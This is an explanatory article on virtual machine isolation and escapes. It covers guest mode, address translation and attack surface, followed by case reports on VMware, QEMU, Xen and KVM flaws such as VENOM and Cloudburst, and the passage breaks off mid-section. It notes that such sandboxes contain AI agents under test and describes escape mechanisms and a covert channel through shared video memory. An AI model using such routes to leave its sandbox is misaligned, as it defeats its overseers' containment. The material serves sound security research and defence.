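# Virtual machine escapes and what they show about containing software

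## How a virtual machine isolates a program, and what counts as an escape

A virtual machine is a computer made of software. To the programs inside, it appears to have its own processor, memory, disks and network card. It runs its own operating system, but it may share a physical computer with dozens of other virtual machines. Cloud providers use virtual machines to put customers who have no reason to trust one another on the same hardware. Malware analysts and people who test AI agents use them to run code that might do damage. Both uses require that a program inside be unable to affect or learn about anything outside, except through channels that someone has deliberately provided.

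A virtual machine escape is a failure of this isolation. The term covers two events, the second of which can happen without the first. Code inside the virtual machine may get to run code on the physical computer, or it may read or change memory outside its own virtual machine.

The guest is the operating system and the programs inside the virtual machine. The host is the physical computer and the software on it that runs the virtual machines. The hypervisor is the software that creates virtual machines and keeps them apart. The host kernel is the core of the host's operating system and has unrestricted access to memory and hardware. Other programs on the host request its services through system calls. The device emulator is host software that imitates disks, network cards and other hardware for the guest.

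On Linux these roles are split between KVM, a module of the host kernel, and an ordinary program, traditionally QEMU. Wilhelm (2021), writing for Google's security research team Project Zero, called KVM the de facto standard hypervisor for Linux-based clouds and said that almost every large provider except Microsoft's Azure used it. KVM handles the processor and memory. The ordinary program uses KVM to create the virtual machine, supplies its memory and emulates most of its devices. Each virtual machine therefore appears on the host as a single process, which an administrator can limit or stop like any other.

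### How the processor holds a guest

Operating-system kernels are designed to control the whole machine. Giving a guest kernel that control over the real hardware would leave it with no isolation, but simulating each of its instructions in software would be slow. Since 2005, Intel and AMD processors have avoided both problems by offering a separate guest mode. Intel (2023) calls the hypervisor's mode "VMX root operation" and the guests' mode "VMX non-root operation". Most guest instructions execute directly on the processor, and the guest kernel runs at the privilege level it was designed for. But certain instructions and events instead cause a VM exit, in which the processor suspends the guest and transfers control to the hypervisor at an address the hypervisor set beforehand. The hypervisor deals with the cause and then resumes the guest, which is called a VM entry.

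A separate barrier protects memory by translating addresses twice. On an ordinary computer, a program uses virtual addresses, and the kernel keeps tables that map them to positions in physical memory. A guest kernel keeps such tables too, but they yield only a "guest physical" address, a position in the memory the guest appears to have. A second set of tables, which the hypervisor maintains, converts that into a real address on the host. A malicious guest kernel can put anything it likes into its own tables, but it can't use them to reach other memory as long as the hypervisor's tables lead only to memory assigned to that guest, because every address still goes through the hypervisor's tables. *The x86 kvm shadow mmu*, in the Linux kernel documentation, states the security requirement that the guest must not touch host memory that the host has not assigned to it.

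When H has no entry for an address, the processor exits to the hypervisor. If the host has not yet supplied that piece of memory, KVM fills in the entry and the guest continues. If the address refers to a control register on an emulated device, the access becomes a request to the device's code.

So the hardware enforces H, but software writes it, and that software is sometimes complex. Older processors support only one translation, so KVM has to merge G and H into a single table and update it as the guest changes G. A guest that runs its own guests needs three translations, but the hardware offers at most two, so KVM again has to merge tables. An error in this code can break the isolation even when the processor works as designed.

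QEMU can also run a guest without any of these processor features, by translating its instructions in software. In QEMU's *Security*, the project's statement of what users may rely on, the developers tell users not to count on this mode for isolation and say they do not treat flaws in it as security bugs. Whether a virtual machine can be relied on to isolate a program therefore depends partly on which kind it is.

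### The path of one packet

Suppose a Linux host runs a guest with KVM and QEMU, and a program in the guest sends a message over the network. The guest has a virtio-net card. Virtio is an open standard for virtual devices, in which a driver in the guest and a device on the host exchange data through queues in shared memory. The program makes a system call to the guest kernel, whose network code wraps the message in a packet. The virtio-net driver places the packet in a queue, behind a short header with processing instructions, then writes to a "doorbell", an address that stands for a register on the card.

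Up to this point the message has involved only guest code. The doorbell write causes a VM exit. Engineers at Oracle and Red Hat have documented what follows, and the host code involved is, in order:

| Host code | Where it runs | What it does | What the guest supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| KVM's exit handling | Host kernel | Recognises the doorbell and wakes QEMU | The address and value of the write |
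| QEMU's virtio-net device | QEMU's process | Finds the packet in the queue and reads it | Buffer locations and lengths, the header, the packet |
| TUN/TAP driver | Host kernel | Turns the data QEMU writes into a packet on a virtual network interface | The packet, by way of QEMU |
| Network stack, with a bridge or the virtual switch Open vSwitch | Host kernel | Forwards the packet towards the physical card | Addresses and other fields in the packet |
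| Driver of the physical card | Host kernel | Passes the packet to the hardware | The packet's length and contents |

Even this division is coarse. *Analysis of the virtio-net Technology* (2020), from the developers of the Linux distribution openEuler, splits the TUN/TAP entry into two drivers, one for the file that QEMU writes to and one for the virtual network card behind it.

The attack surface of a host is all the host code that a guest can cause to run on data the guest chooses, including everything in the right-hand column of the table. If QEMU's network code copied as many bytes as the guest declared, without checking that its own buffer was large enough, a guest could declare a false length and overwrite other parts of QEMU's memory. Neither guest mode nor the second translation would prevent this, because QEMU would be writing to its own memory. The code that handles other devices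 and incoming packets adds to the attack surface.

Shortening the list also does not always make the host safer. According to Oracle, an unoptimised round trip for a packet takes two VM exits, two VM entries and two switches between the kernel and QEMU, which becomes a bottleneck at high traffic. A common remedy, vhost-net, moves queue handling from QEMU into the host kernel. QEMU no longer handles the packets, but the kernel now interprets the buffer locations and lengths that the guest supplied. Oracle lists the larger kernel attack surface as one of the drawbacks.

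In another variant, a separate host process reads the queue continuously, so the guest does not have to notify the host. Data can thus reach host code through shared memory without a VM exit, and a list of exits would miss part of the attack surface. The documentation of gVisor, an open-source sandbox for untrusted programs, like many descriptions of virtual machines, calls the VM exit the only way out of one, which is right for control of the processor but not for data.

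### What containers, virtual machines and microVMs share with the host

A container is a group of processes that the host kernel keeps apart from the others on the machine. It has no kernel of its own, so its programs make system calls directly to the host kernel. Linux offers more than 300 of these calls, and gVisor's developers describe a program in a container as "only one system call away from host compromise". An administrator can block broad or risky calls, but programs that depend on them will stop working. Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) also notes that containers give code direct access to some of the kernel's functions.

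In an ordinary virtual machine, a program's system calls go to the guest kernel. The guest and host share only the hypervisor, the device emulator and whatever host kernel code those two call on the guest's behalf. The emulator can be large, because it imitates many kinds of hardware, some of them obsolete.

MicroVMs keep the processor's barriers but emulate fewer devices. The best-known program for running them is Firecracker, from Amazon Web Services, which replaces QEMU and works with KVM. According to *Firecracker* (2020), the paper that describes it, the program omits USB, video and audio devices. AWS says it also has no emulated BIOS. Firecracker still uses the host kernel's TUN/TAP interfaces, scheduler and memory management. A microVM therefore replaces the QEMU entry in the packet's path with something smaller but leaves most of the kernel entries unchanged.

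Ranking the three by name alone would be a mistake. gVisor's *Security Model* argues that using virtualization hardware does not by itself make a system more or less secure, and that much depends on what the host kernel and supporting programs expose. gVisor's developers are promoting an alternative to virtual machines, but the vhost-net case supports their argument. A virtual machine with many devices and an unconfined emulator may give an attacker far more to exploit than a small one does, even though both rely on the same processor features.

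Hypervisors also differ in what they run on. Robert Goldberg distinguished two types in 1973. Type 1 hypervisors, such as Xen, Microsoft's Hyper-V and VMware ESXi, run directly on the hardware. Type 2 hypervisors, such as the desktop products VirtualBox and VMware Workstation, run inside a conventional operating system. KVM doesn't fit either type well, because it turns the host's Linux kernel into a hypervisor. As Bonzini (2014) pointed out, KVM therefore shares an address space with the rest of that kernel, including its device drivers. This means a flaw in a driver unrelated to virtualization can endanger the guests if an attacker can reach it.

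A type 1 hypervisor can have less code under it, but the device code still has to run somewhere. Xen puts it in a privileged virtual machine, which can run a copy of QEMU for each guest. An attacker who takes over that privileged machine has little need to attack the hypervisor. The type of hypervisor indicates where the device code runs and with what privileges, but is not enough on its own to determine how strong the isolation is.

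### Degrees of failure

The mildest result of an attack on the host is a crash. A guest that crashes its own device emulator stops only itself, so QEMU's developers do not treat a deliberate abort in their code as a security flaw if triggering it requires root privileges in the guest. They may treat it as one if an unprivileged user in the guest can trigger it. Crashing the host kernel is worse, because every other guest on the machine stops too. Neither crash is an escape, because no guest code runs outside the virtual machine and the guest cannot read any memory outside it.

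Reading the host's memory is one kind of escape. That memory may hold encryption keys or another customer's data. It may also reveal where programs are located in memory, which can help with a further attack because operating systems randomize those addresses to make programs harder to take over. Some of these attacks use a side channel, inferring data from timing or other physical effects of computation. They can work even when the hypervisor's logic has no mistakes.

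QEMU's developers define escaping the virtual machine as gaining the ability to run code in the device emulator. The attacker can then make system calls to the host kernel, which no guest can do directly. What else the attacker gains depends on how the operator has confined the emulator process. Without restrictions, the attacker may already have access to the operator's files. QEMU's developers recommend running the process as an unprivileged user with access only to its own guest's resources, and Linux can also block system calls the process does not need. With all these restrictions in place, the attacker is in roughly the same position as a program in a container, confined to a restricted process but able to make some system calls to the host kernel.

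According to Wilhelm, an operator can sandbox the device emulator but not KVM, so an attacker who runs code in the host kernel has compromised the whole system, including the other guests. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reported in its account of a 2019 talk by the KVM contributor Jun Nakajima that the kernel's ordinary map of physical memory gives it access to guest memory even where it does not strictly need it.

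The last of these outcomes, an attacker in one guest reaching another, matters most to a cloud customer. The obvious route is to take control of the host kernel, but there are others. A side channel may expose a neighbour's memory without the attacker running any code on the host, and an emulator process wrongly given access to a neighbour's disk image would expose the files on it. An attacker therefore does not have to achieve these outcomes in order, and a reported escape is hard to assess without knowing which of them the attack achieved.

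### Leaving through a permitted connection

The same packet could carry stolen data out of the guest. The program can send it because somebody configured a network connection, and KVM, QEMU and the host kernel would all be working as their programmers intended. This is a containment failure if the virtual machine was meant to keep the program's output inside, but it is not an escape, because no code ran on the host and no memory outside the virtual machine was exposed.

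The same holds for a program that uses its connection to log in to another computer with a password it found, or to exploit a server elsewhere on the network. gVisor's developers write that "A sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture." They note that an attacker who takes over a program inside gVisor keeps whatever access the sandbox's configuration gives that program, and does not need to break out if the host offers a vulnerable service over the network.

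An attack on that vulnerable service is a borderline case, better classed as a network attack than as an escape. It ends with code from the guest running on the host, as an escape does, but any computer on the same network could have carried it out, and a perfect hypervisor would not have prevented it. An incident of one kind is poor evidence about the other, and in practice the two need different remedies. An operator closes a network exit by changing firewall rules or removing credentials, and deals with an escape by repairing or replacing the software that forms the boundary.

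### What the attacker starts with

Security engineers usually assume that the attacker fully controls the guest, including its kernel. QEMU's developers list the guest among the things that may be "buggy or malicious". This assumption is realistic for a cloud, where a customer who rents a virtual machine has root access to it and can replace the virtio-net driver with one that writes any length or address into the queue.

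In other settings, assuming that the attacker has root in the guest is a worst case. A program running under an ordinary account in the guest can send packets, but it normally cannot write to the queue or the doorbell itself. It would first have to take over the guest kernel, which requires a separate flaw. An attack that begins with root in the guest is therefore a complete attack against a cloud provider, but only part of the attack needed against someone who has confined a program more tightly inside its guest.

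Published flaws usually have a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. CVE-2021-29657, for example, is a flaw that Wilhelm found in KVM. Having a CVE number doesn't mean that a flaw can be used for an escape. QEMU's developers usually fix low-severity flaws as routine bugs, without a CVE number. A patch is a change to the software that removes a flaw, and it protects a host only after the operator installs it. A zero-day is a flaw that somebody uses or demonstrates before a fix exists. It stops being a zero-day once a patch is released, although hosts without the patch are still exposed.

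An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of a flaw, and an exploit chain uses several flaws one after another, each providing what the next one needs. An attacker with an ordinary account in a guest might use a chain to take over the guest kernel, read enough of QEMU's memory to locate its code, run code in QEMU, and from there attack the host kernel. Patching any one of those flaws breaks the chain until the attacker finds a substitute. A flaw in KVM can make the chain much shorter, because it may let the attacker get from the guest kernel to the host kernel without going through QEMU.

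## Case reports: flaws in emulated devices and file-sharing features

In the best-documented early escapes, researchers exploited flaws in the device emulator or in a feature for moving files between guest and host. These flaws let them make host software misuse access it already had, without attacking the processor's barriers.

An emulator has to reproduce a device closely enough that an ordinary driver works with it. This requires code for the registers, timers, half-finished commands and queues of data in memory that drivers rely on, and much of that code acts on values the guest chose. The designers of physical disk controllers had little reason to defend them against the operating system, which already controlled the whole machine, but in a virtual machine the same interface is a security boundary. Ordinary drivers send sensible commands in a sensible order, so an emulator can work for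 years while mishandling requests that no ordinary driver makes.

QEMU's device code is written in C, which adds to the risk because C does not check that a program stays inside each block of memory it sets aside. Programmers have to write that check themselves. They also have to release memory the program no longer needs and make sure nothing uses it afterwards. Memory-safe languages such as Rust do much of this automatically.

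### VMware's shared folders, 2007 and 2008

The earliest two cases exploited file paths rather than memory errors. VMware's desktop products let a user share a host folder with the guest. When a program in the guest wants a file, it sends a path relative to that folder, and code on the host opens the file. In a path, two dots mean "the folder above this one", so a path with enough of them would lead out of the shared folder to the top of the host's disk, then down into any other folder. The host code has to refuse such paths. An attack that gets one past the check is called a path traversal.

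Greg MacManus of the security company iDefense found the first flaw, CVE-2007-1744, in the code that checked whether file names were safe. According to iDefense's *VMware Workstation Shared Folders Directory Traversal Vulnerability* (2007), code in the guest could read or write files anywhere on the host, with the rights of the user running VMware Workstation. The attack needed at least one shared folder. VMware turned the feature on by default but shared no folders until the user chose one. If the user had marked the folder read-only, the attacker could only read files. The attacker did not need VMware Tools, the add-on users were supposed to install in the guest before sharing folders, because the vulnerable code was on the host and accepted requests from any program that could imitate the protocol.

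Gerardo Richarte of another security company, Core Security, found the second flaw, CVE-2008-0923, while writing an exploit for the first. Core Security's *Path Traversal Vulnerability in VMware's Shared Folders Implementation* (2008) traces both to the same mistake. The guest sent the path encoded as UTF-8, but the Windows host needed it in UTF-16, and VMware's code checked the path for a pair of dots before converting it. The conversion silently dropped any bytes that were not valid UTF-8, so a path could pass the check and then contain a pair of dots when Windows opened it. VMware fixed the first flaw by making the conversion reject invalid bytes, but still ran the check before the conversion.

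Core's researchers thought it was wrong in principle to check a path before converting it, even before they found an input that got past the check. They wrote a short program that converted possible byte sequences exactly as VMware did, and it found several that passed the check but became dots when converted. Using one of these, they listed the top folder of the host's disk from inside the guest and copied a file into it.

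An attacker who reads a host's files can steal data, but this is not by itself an escape. Being able to write files is nearly one, because an attacker who can write to the host's system folder can leave a program there for Windows to run the next time it starts.

Core reported the flaw on 16 October 2007. VMware planned a fix for December, then for January, and announced it on 18 March 2008, three weeks after Core had published the details. Until then, users could protect themselves by turning off shared folders. Neither advisory gives a date for the original mistake of checking the path too early, but attackers could still exploit it for almost a year after iDefense's first report of 20 March 2007. VMware Server was not vulnerable because it had no shared folders.

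### Cloudburst, 2009

A virtual graphics card is harder for users to do without than shared folders, and guests had one in all of VMware's products. Kostya Kortchinsky of the security company Immunity examined the card in *CLOUDBURST* (2009) and explained that it shares two regions of memory with the guest. One holds the pixels on the screen. The other is a queue in which the guest places drawing commands, which a process on the host reads and executes. Kortchinsky thought the queue was the more promising target because "parsing means potential bugs."

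One of the commands copies a rectangle of pixels from one part of the screen to another. The guest supplies the positions of the source and destination rectangles and their shared width and height. The host code checked that both rectangles lay within the screen, but it did the sums with signed numbers, which can be negative. When a signed sum is too large for the fixed number of bits used to store it, it wraps round to a negative value. In eight bits, for example, signed numbers run from −128 to 127, and 100 plus 100 comes out as −56. A negative result is less than the width of any screen, so it passes a check for numbers that are too large. VMware used 32 bits, but the same thing could happen with larger numbers.

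If the source rectangle lay outside the screen, the host process copied its own memory into the shared pixels, where the guest could read it. In the released versions of the products, Kortchinsky could read almost any part of the process's memory this way, which is already an escape in the sense of reading memory outside the virtual machine. If the destination rectangle lay outside the screen, the host process overwrote its own memory. VMware's checks on the destination were stricter, so Kortchinsky could reach only a few kilobytes, which he judged was probably not enough for an attack on any platform.

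Even so, Kortchinsky ran code reliably on hosts with Workstation 6.5.0 and 6.5.1, under both Linux and Windows Vista, and on a host with ESX Server 4.0. The exploit worked even though the hosts randomized memory addresses and blocked code from running in memory meant for data. The paper describes only one of the flaws Kortchinsky used, so readers can follow the leak but not every step from there to running code.

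Kortchinsky's exploit also let an attacker communicate with the host after the escape. The host might have no network connection that the guest could reach, so the exploit passed messages through the video memory that guest and host already shared. A program in the guest could send and receive them with ordinary graphics functions and without administrator rights. An attacker who had already taken over the host process could therefore have kept communicating with it even if the guest was disconnected from the network.

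*The 2009 Pwnie Nominee For Best Privilege Escalation Bug* (Pwnie Awards, 2009) cited Immunity's video of Cloudburst as proof that escape exploits were real. Many people at the time doubted that such attacks existed outside talks and papers, and the nomination compared them to unicorns, which most people had heard of but never seen.

Accounts differed on which products were at risk. Immunity sold subscribers exploits for testing their own systems, and on 4 April 2009 it announced that Cloudburst was available to some of them (Aitel, 2009). A follow-up message said that VMware's server hypervisors, ESX and ESXi, were not vulnerable "to my knowledge". VMware's advisory for the flaw (CVE-2009-1244), *VMSA-2009-0006* (2009), lists both as affected. VMware released a fixed version of Workstation on 1 April but did not patch ESX and ESXi until 10 April. Some subscribers therefore had the exploit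 for six days before VMware fixed the flaw in ESX, although that version of the exploit may not have worked on ESX.

Kortchinsky believed that the simpler drawing commands, including the rectangle copy, went back to the first VMware products, and VMware listed several older release lines as affected. Neither gave the year the mistake entered the code.

### Virtunoid, 2011

QEMU imitates physical computers that let people remove a device while the machine is running. The guest requests the removal by writing to a control register, and QEMU frees the memory that held the device's state so it can be reused. If another part of QEMU keeps using the old address, the error is a use-after-free, and the program treats whatever is now in that memory as the original data.

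Nelson Elhage found a flaw in QEMU, CVE-2011-1751, and named his exploit Virtunoid. Matousek (2011) explained the cause for Red Hat in *CVE-2011-1751 qemu*. A guest could request the removal of a bridge chip that connects older devices to the rest of the machine. QEMU did not check whether the chip was removable, and removing it also removed everything attached to it, including the clock. The clock had set timers, each holding the address of a function for QEMU to call when the time was up. QEMU freed the clock's memory but left the timers on its list of active ones. When the next timer ran out, QEMU looked in the freed memory for the function to call.

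Usually QEMU would crash. But if the guest had meanwhile got QEMU to reuse that memory for data the guest chose, the guest could control what code QEMU ran next. Matousek described this as possible "under some circumstances" and noted that randomized addresses made it harder. Elhage showed that the attack could work in practice and presented it at the Black Hat and DEF CON conferences that August. The talk was about breaking out of KVM, but the flaw was in QEMU and did not involve KVM's handling of the processor and memory.

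In *BlackHat/DEFCON 2011 talk* (2011), a post on the personal blog Made of Bugs, Elhage credited the discovery to a simple fuzzer, a program that feeds another program large amounts of unusual input and watches for failures.

Virtunoid was also a fairly new flaw. Matousek tested the older QEMU code in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 5 and found it unaffected, because the clock there was not attached to the bridge. Version 6 was vulnerable because its newer design connected the two. The clock's developers had not expected anyone to remove it, and the code for removing devices was written as if every device could be removed safely. Either assumption might have been harmless without the other. The fix was to check whether a device permits removal before removing it. Red Hat released its fix on 19 May 2011, 23 days after Matousek opened the bug report.

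### VENOM, 2015

QEMU also emulates a floppy disk controller. The emulated controller stores incoming commands in a 512-byte buffer, a block of memory of fixed size. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes past the end of a buffer and overwrites whatever it keeps next to it. Jason Geffner of the security company CrowdStrike discovered that a guest could overflow the floppy controller's buffer. CrowdStrike named the flaw VENOM (CVE-2015-3456).

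Geffner explained the mechanism in CrowdStrike's *VENOM Vulnerability Details*. The buffer's positions run from 0 to 511. A counter holds the position for the next byte and goes up by one each time the guest sends a byte. The first byte identifies a command, and QEMU looks up how many parameter bytes must follow. When the counter equals the expected total, QEMU carries out the command, and the command's own code sets the counter back to 0. Commands are short (a disk read takes nine bytes in all), so the counter stays far below 512 as long as every command resets it. The code that stores each byte did not check that the counter was below 512.

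Of the 32 commands, 30 reset the counter at once. Another resets it only after 20 milliseconds, and QEMU keeps accepting bytes while the timer runs. The remaining one, which sets options for the drive, takes five parameters and for some values finishes without a reset. Its code does include a branch for errors that would have reset the counter, but that branch runs only when the expected total is greater than 7, and for this command the total is always 6. The counter then behaves as follows:

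| Moment | Counter with the reset | Counter without the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Before the command | 0 | 0 |
| After the command byte and five parameters | 6 | 6 |
| When the command has finished | 0 | 6 |
| After 506 more bytes | Back to 0 after each further command | 512 |

QEMU never stops the count, because it tests only whether the counter equals 6, and the counter has already passed that value. The buffer is full once it holds 512 bytes. The next byte goes to position 512, the first position outside the buffer, and the guest chooses the value of that byte and every byte after it.

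The patch forces every access to stay within the buffer, according to the patch description reproduced in *XSA-133*, a page from the IPADS laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. If the developers had corrected only the two commands, a command added later might have made the same mistake. Infosec Institute's *VENOM Vulnerability Opens Millions of Virtual Machines to Attack* dates the flaw to 2004, when developers first added the floppy controller to QEMU, about eleven years before the patch. Geffner's *VENOM (CVE-2015-3456)* (2015) reports that CrowdStrike sent the details to a private mailing list for Linux distributors on 30 April 2015 and that the developers released the patch on 13 May.

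### A floppy controller without a floppy drive

Few virtual machines needed a floppy drive by 2015, but Matousek (2015), in *VENOM, don't get bitten*, warned Red Hat's customers that machines without one were still at risk. QEMU offered two basic designs of virtual PC, and both gave the guest access to the floppy controller regardless of the floppy settings. Those settings only determined whether the guest had a drive, because the controller was part of the emulated motherboard.

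Xen had gone further and tried to disable the floppy device by default. But Dunlap (2015) explained in *Xen Security Advisory 133 (CVE-2015-3456)* that a separate bug in QEMU left it only partly disabled, and that enough of it still worked for an attacker to exploit VENOM. VMware's shared folders had posed a similar problem, because the host code accepted requests even from guests without VMware Tools. Removing a device from the configuration protects the host only if the device's code then stops responding to the guest. It is safer to leave the code out of the program, as Firecracker's developers did with most devices.

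As with any takeover of the emulator, the damage VENOM could do depended on how the operator had confined the QEMU process. In the worst case, Matousek said, the attacker would have root on the host. Xen Project's *Privilege escalation via emulated floppy disk drive* (2015) recommended moving each guest's QEMU into a separate small virtual machine, so that the attacker would take over only that machine. The Xen Project told some operators about the flaw before the public announcement and let them install the patch early. But it forbade them to move QEMU into separate machines on public clouds until the announcement, because customers might notice the change from inside their guests.

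### From overflow to working escape

When CrowdStrike announced VENOM, nobody had publicly shown that it could do more than crash QEMU. Matousek wrote the same day that Red Hat believed an attacker could use it to run code but had not seen a working example. eWeek's *VENOM Driver Flaw Puts Cloud Services, Virtualized Servers at Risk* noted that CrowdStrike had given the flaw a cobra logo and its own website. The company had published little technical detail. Geffner announced the flaw on a security mailing list, whose moderator complained that people were asking whether it was "actually exploitable or just hype". Geffner posted the full analysis to the list the next day.

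Marcus Meissner of the Linux company SUSE wrote the first public test program for VENOM to confirm that the patch worked. He told Threatpost that he meant it only to crash QEMU, so it did not show whether the flaw was as serious as CrowdStrike had claimed. Core Security's catalogue later included a VENOM exploit that escapes from the guest and runs code on the host. That is good evidence that CrowdStrike was right about the severity, at least on the systems for which Core built the exploit.

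A full escape usually requires more than an overflow, because addresses in the emulator's memory are randomized and the attacker must first learn where things are. Cloudburst's rectangle copy revealed such information. In 2016 Xu Liu and Shengping Wang of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 demonstrated an escape from QEMU running with KVM that used two flaws, each in a different emulated network card. According to an article in the hacker magazine Phrack, one flaw leaked memory and the other was a buffer overflow. Liu and Wang did not release their exploit, but the Phrack article presents new working exploits for both flaws.

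### The same devices, years later

Emulated devices remained a source of escapes after VENOM. The Register's *Xen reports new guest-host escape, this time through CD-ROMs* (2015) covered another QEMU flaw, CVE-2015-5154, about two and a half months later. It also let a guest take over the QEMU process, through the emulated CD-ROM drive. Unlike VENOM, this flaw depended on the guest's configuration, because only guests with such a drive could exploit it.

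In 2018, it was still possible to escape through VMware's virtual graphics card, and *Straight Outta VMware* (Sialveras, 2018) described modern techniques for doing so. Two further flaws from that year, CVE-2018-6981, which was in a virtual network adapter, and CVE-2018-6982, involved uninitialised memory. When a program sets memory aside, the memory still contains whatever an earlier use left there. If the program reads it before writing its own values, it acts on the leftover data, which an attacker may have been able to influence. Researchers combined the two flaws in the first public escape from VMware ESXi, a separate product from the ESX Server that Kortchinsky had attacked.

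In 2020 VMware disclosed ten flaws (CVE-2020-3962 to CVE-2020-3971) in code including its graphics, USB and network-adapter code. Some could lead to an escape. Attackers have since used VMware flaws against real targets.

### How far the cases generalise

A demonstrated escape proves that the boundary in that product and version can fail in that way. One case is enough to refute a claim that a guest cannot escape. It also reveals a particular wrong assumption, which developers can look for elsewhere. The VMware shared-folder flaws, for instance, are a reason to examine any code that checks a name before converting it.

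These cases do not show the rate at which people find such flaws. Calculating it would require knowing how many people had searched, for how long, in which products, and what they failed to find. VENOM may have stayed in the code for eleven years because it was hard to find or because hardly anyone had looked. Elhage's success with a simple fuzzer makes the second explanation more plausible for QEMU around 2011. Someone may also have found a flaw before it was publicly reported and kept quiet about it.

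Where researchers choose to look also affects which components have reported flaws. In 2013 the security blog Insinuator reviewed seven well-known escapes or groups of escape flaws from 2007 to 2012, including Cloudburst and Virtunoid. Most involved added functions, and only two involved a hypervisor's core work of scheduling and isolation. The reviewer warned against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases, but also said that anyone researching escapes should start with the added functions. If others reasoned the same way, they would have found more flaws there even if the core had just as many. Counts of flaws by component have the same problem because they depend on the same searches.

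The review also found no public escape from Microsoft's Hyper-V and suggested that Microsoft's experience in securing operating systems might be the reason. That explanation may have been partly right, but in 2017 Microsoft disclosed flaws in Hyper-V that could let a guest run code on the host. The earlier lack of reports was weak evidence that Hyper-V had no such flaws.

Summaries of cases can also be unreliable. Insinuator attributed Cloudburst to a lack of access control in VMware's 3D graphics, but the flaw Kortchinsky published was an arithmetic error in a 2D command. Insinuator's description might fit one of the flaws Kortchinsky left out of the paper, but readers cannot check.

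In 2021, a decade after Virtunoid, Wilhelm described an escape through KVM itself. To Wilhelm's knowledge, it was the first public account of a KVM escape that did not depend on a flaw in QEMU or another program outside the kernel. KVM has much less code than QEMU and may well have had fewer flaws, but attackers also had little reason to look for flaws in KVM while escaping through QEMU was easier.

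## Case reports: flaws in the hypervisor core and the host kernel

Attackers have since gained good reasons to look below the device emulator. Newer emulators, such as Firecracker and Google's crosvm, are written in Rust, which prevents most of the memory errors behind the escapes from QEMU. The big cloud providers probably don't run an unmodified QEMU either. Wilhelm pointed out that a flaw in KVM lets an attacker avoid both obstacles. A provider that writes its own emulator is likely to use much the same KVM as everyone else, so one exploit may work against products that share only the kernel. Confining the emulator, which could limit the damage from VENOM, does not help against such a flaw.

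Many of the best-documented flaws at this level come from a similar mistake. The hypervisor or kernel correctly checks data that the guest controls, but the data changes before the software uses it, or another piece of code interprets it differently.

### Xen: a return instruction and two shortcuts

Xen is older than the processors' guest mode. Its original guests were paravirtualized, meaning developers had modified their kernels to run without full privileges and to call Xen for operations that required them. Three serious flaws affected paravirtualized guests.

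The first, CVE-2012-0217, involved SYSRET, an instruction that a kernel or hypervisor uses to return to less privileged code. The return address must have a certain form, because the processors of the time used only 48 of its 64 bits, and the processor raises an error otherwise. AMD's processors drop the hypervisor's privileges before raising the error, so it occurs in the guest. Intel's raise it while the hypervisor's privileges are still in force.

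By that point Xen had restored the guest's stack pointer, the register that holds the address where the processor stores data when it handles an error. On an Intel processor, a guest that returned to a malformed address could therefore make the processor write to a location the guest had chosen, with the hypervisor's privileges, and so take over the host.

AMD had designed the instruction, and code that followed AMD's description was safe on AMD's processors but unsafe on Intel's. Intel maintained that its processors behaved as its own manual described. In Windows, FreeBSD and NetBSD, the same flaw let an ordinary program take over the kernel. Linux's developers had fixed their version in 2006, six years before the Xen Project's advisory. The Xen developers fixed theirs by making Xen check the address before executing the instruction.

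The other two flaws were in Xen's handling of page tables. The processor translated a paravirtualized guest's memory addresses using only the guest's own tables, which contained real host addresses, so isolation depended on Xen checking each change the guest asked for. Xen's main rule was that a guest could read the pages that held its tables but could not write to them. A guest that broke this rule could give itself access to any memory on the machine.

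Full checks took time, so Xen's developers had added shortcuts for changes they considered harmless. One shortcut skipped them when a change left the address in a page-table entry the same. But an entry also contains a flag that tells the processor whether the address is that of a lower-level page table or the start of a two-megabyte block of ordinary memory. The shortcut ignored this flag, so a guest could get Xen to approve an address as a page table and then turn the entry into a large writable block at the same address, with page tables inside it. The Xen Project disclosed this flaw, CVE-2015-7835, in October 2015 and traced it back to version 3.4, released in 2009.

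Nine months later the project disclosed CVE-2016-6258, a flaw in a shortcut for changes that affected only an entry's flags. Some of those changes are harmless, such as clearing the flag that shows a program has used a page, but the developers had treated too many flags as safe, including the one that makes memory writable. Xen allowed a guest to map its own page tables as long as the mapping was read-only, and the shortcut then let the guest make that mapping writable. The advisory listed every version of Xen as vulnerable.

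These two flaws did not affect guests that used the processor's second translation, because the hypervisor does not need to inspect such a guest's own tables. But it does need to inspect a guest's tables when that guest runs guests of its own.

### KVM: settings read twice

KVM lets a guest act as a hypervisor, which is called nested virtualization. Demand for it has grown, partly because some Windows security features need a hypervisor. KVM's developers turned it on by default for both Intel and AMD processors, so it is part of the attack surface unless someone turns it off. In this section, the outer guest is the one that acts as a hypervisor, and the inner guest is the one it runs.

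On an AMD processor, a hypervisor starts a guest by filling in a control block, a page of settings, and then executing an instruction that refers to it. When the outer guest does this, the processor exits to KVM, which has to check the outer guest's settings and build its own control block from them. In CVE-2021-29657, KVM checked the settings in the outer guest's memory and then copied them. An outer guest with more than one processor core could use one to change a setting between the check and the copy. Programmers call this a double fetch, because the code reads the same data twice and relies on both reads returning the same values.

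KVM made only three checks at that point, and bypassing two of them would not help an attacker, so the flaw seemed minor at first. The third check concerned a setting that makes the processor exit to the outer guest if the inner guest tries to start its own guest. AMD's hardware requires this setting to be on, and the rest of KVM's code assumed it was. With the setting off, KVM handled the attempt itself and saved the inner guest's state in the space reserved for the outer guest's.

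Wilhelm traced the damage to one item in that state, the address of a table that specifies which special registers a guest may use without an exit. KVM kept the outer guest's table for as long as the guest's virtual processor existed, but freed the inner guest's table when the guest turned nested virtualization off. After the mix-up, the processor could go on reading permissions from the freed memory, and whatever the host had since stored there might give the guest direct access to registers that control the host. Wilhelm was confident from the start that he could use this to run code on the host, but it took him several weeks.

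KVM's developers introduced this freeing in October 2020, when they began to allocate the memory for nested guests only on demand. The double fetch was not exploitable before then. Wilhelm found it about five months later and the developers patched it at the end of March 2021, so Wilhelm expected that most real hosts had not been exposed. Since the patch, KVM copies the settings first and then checks the copy, which the guest cannot reach.

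### Shadow page tables and Januscape

In nested virtualization, memory is harder to handle than settings. An inner guest needs three address translations, but the processor cannot perform all three. KVM therefore merges the last two, from the inner guest's apparent physical memory to the outer guest's and from there to the host's, into one table called a shadow page table.

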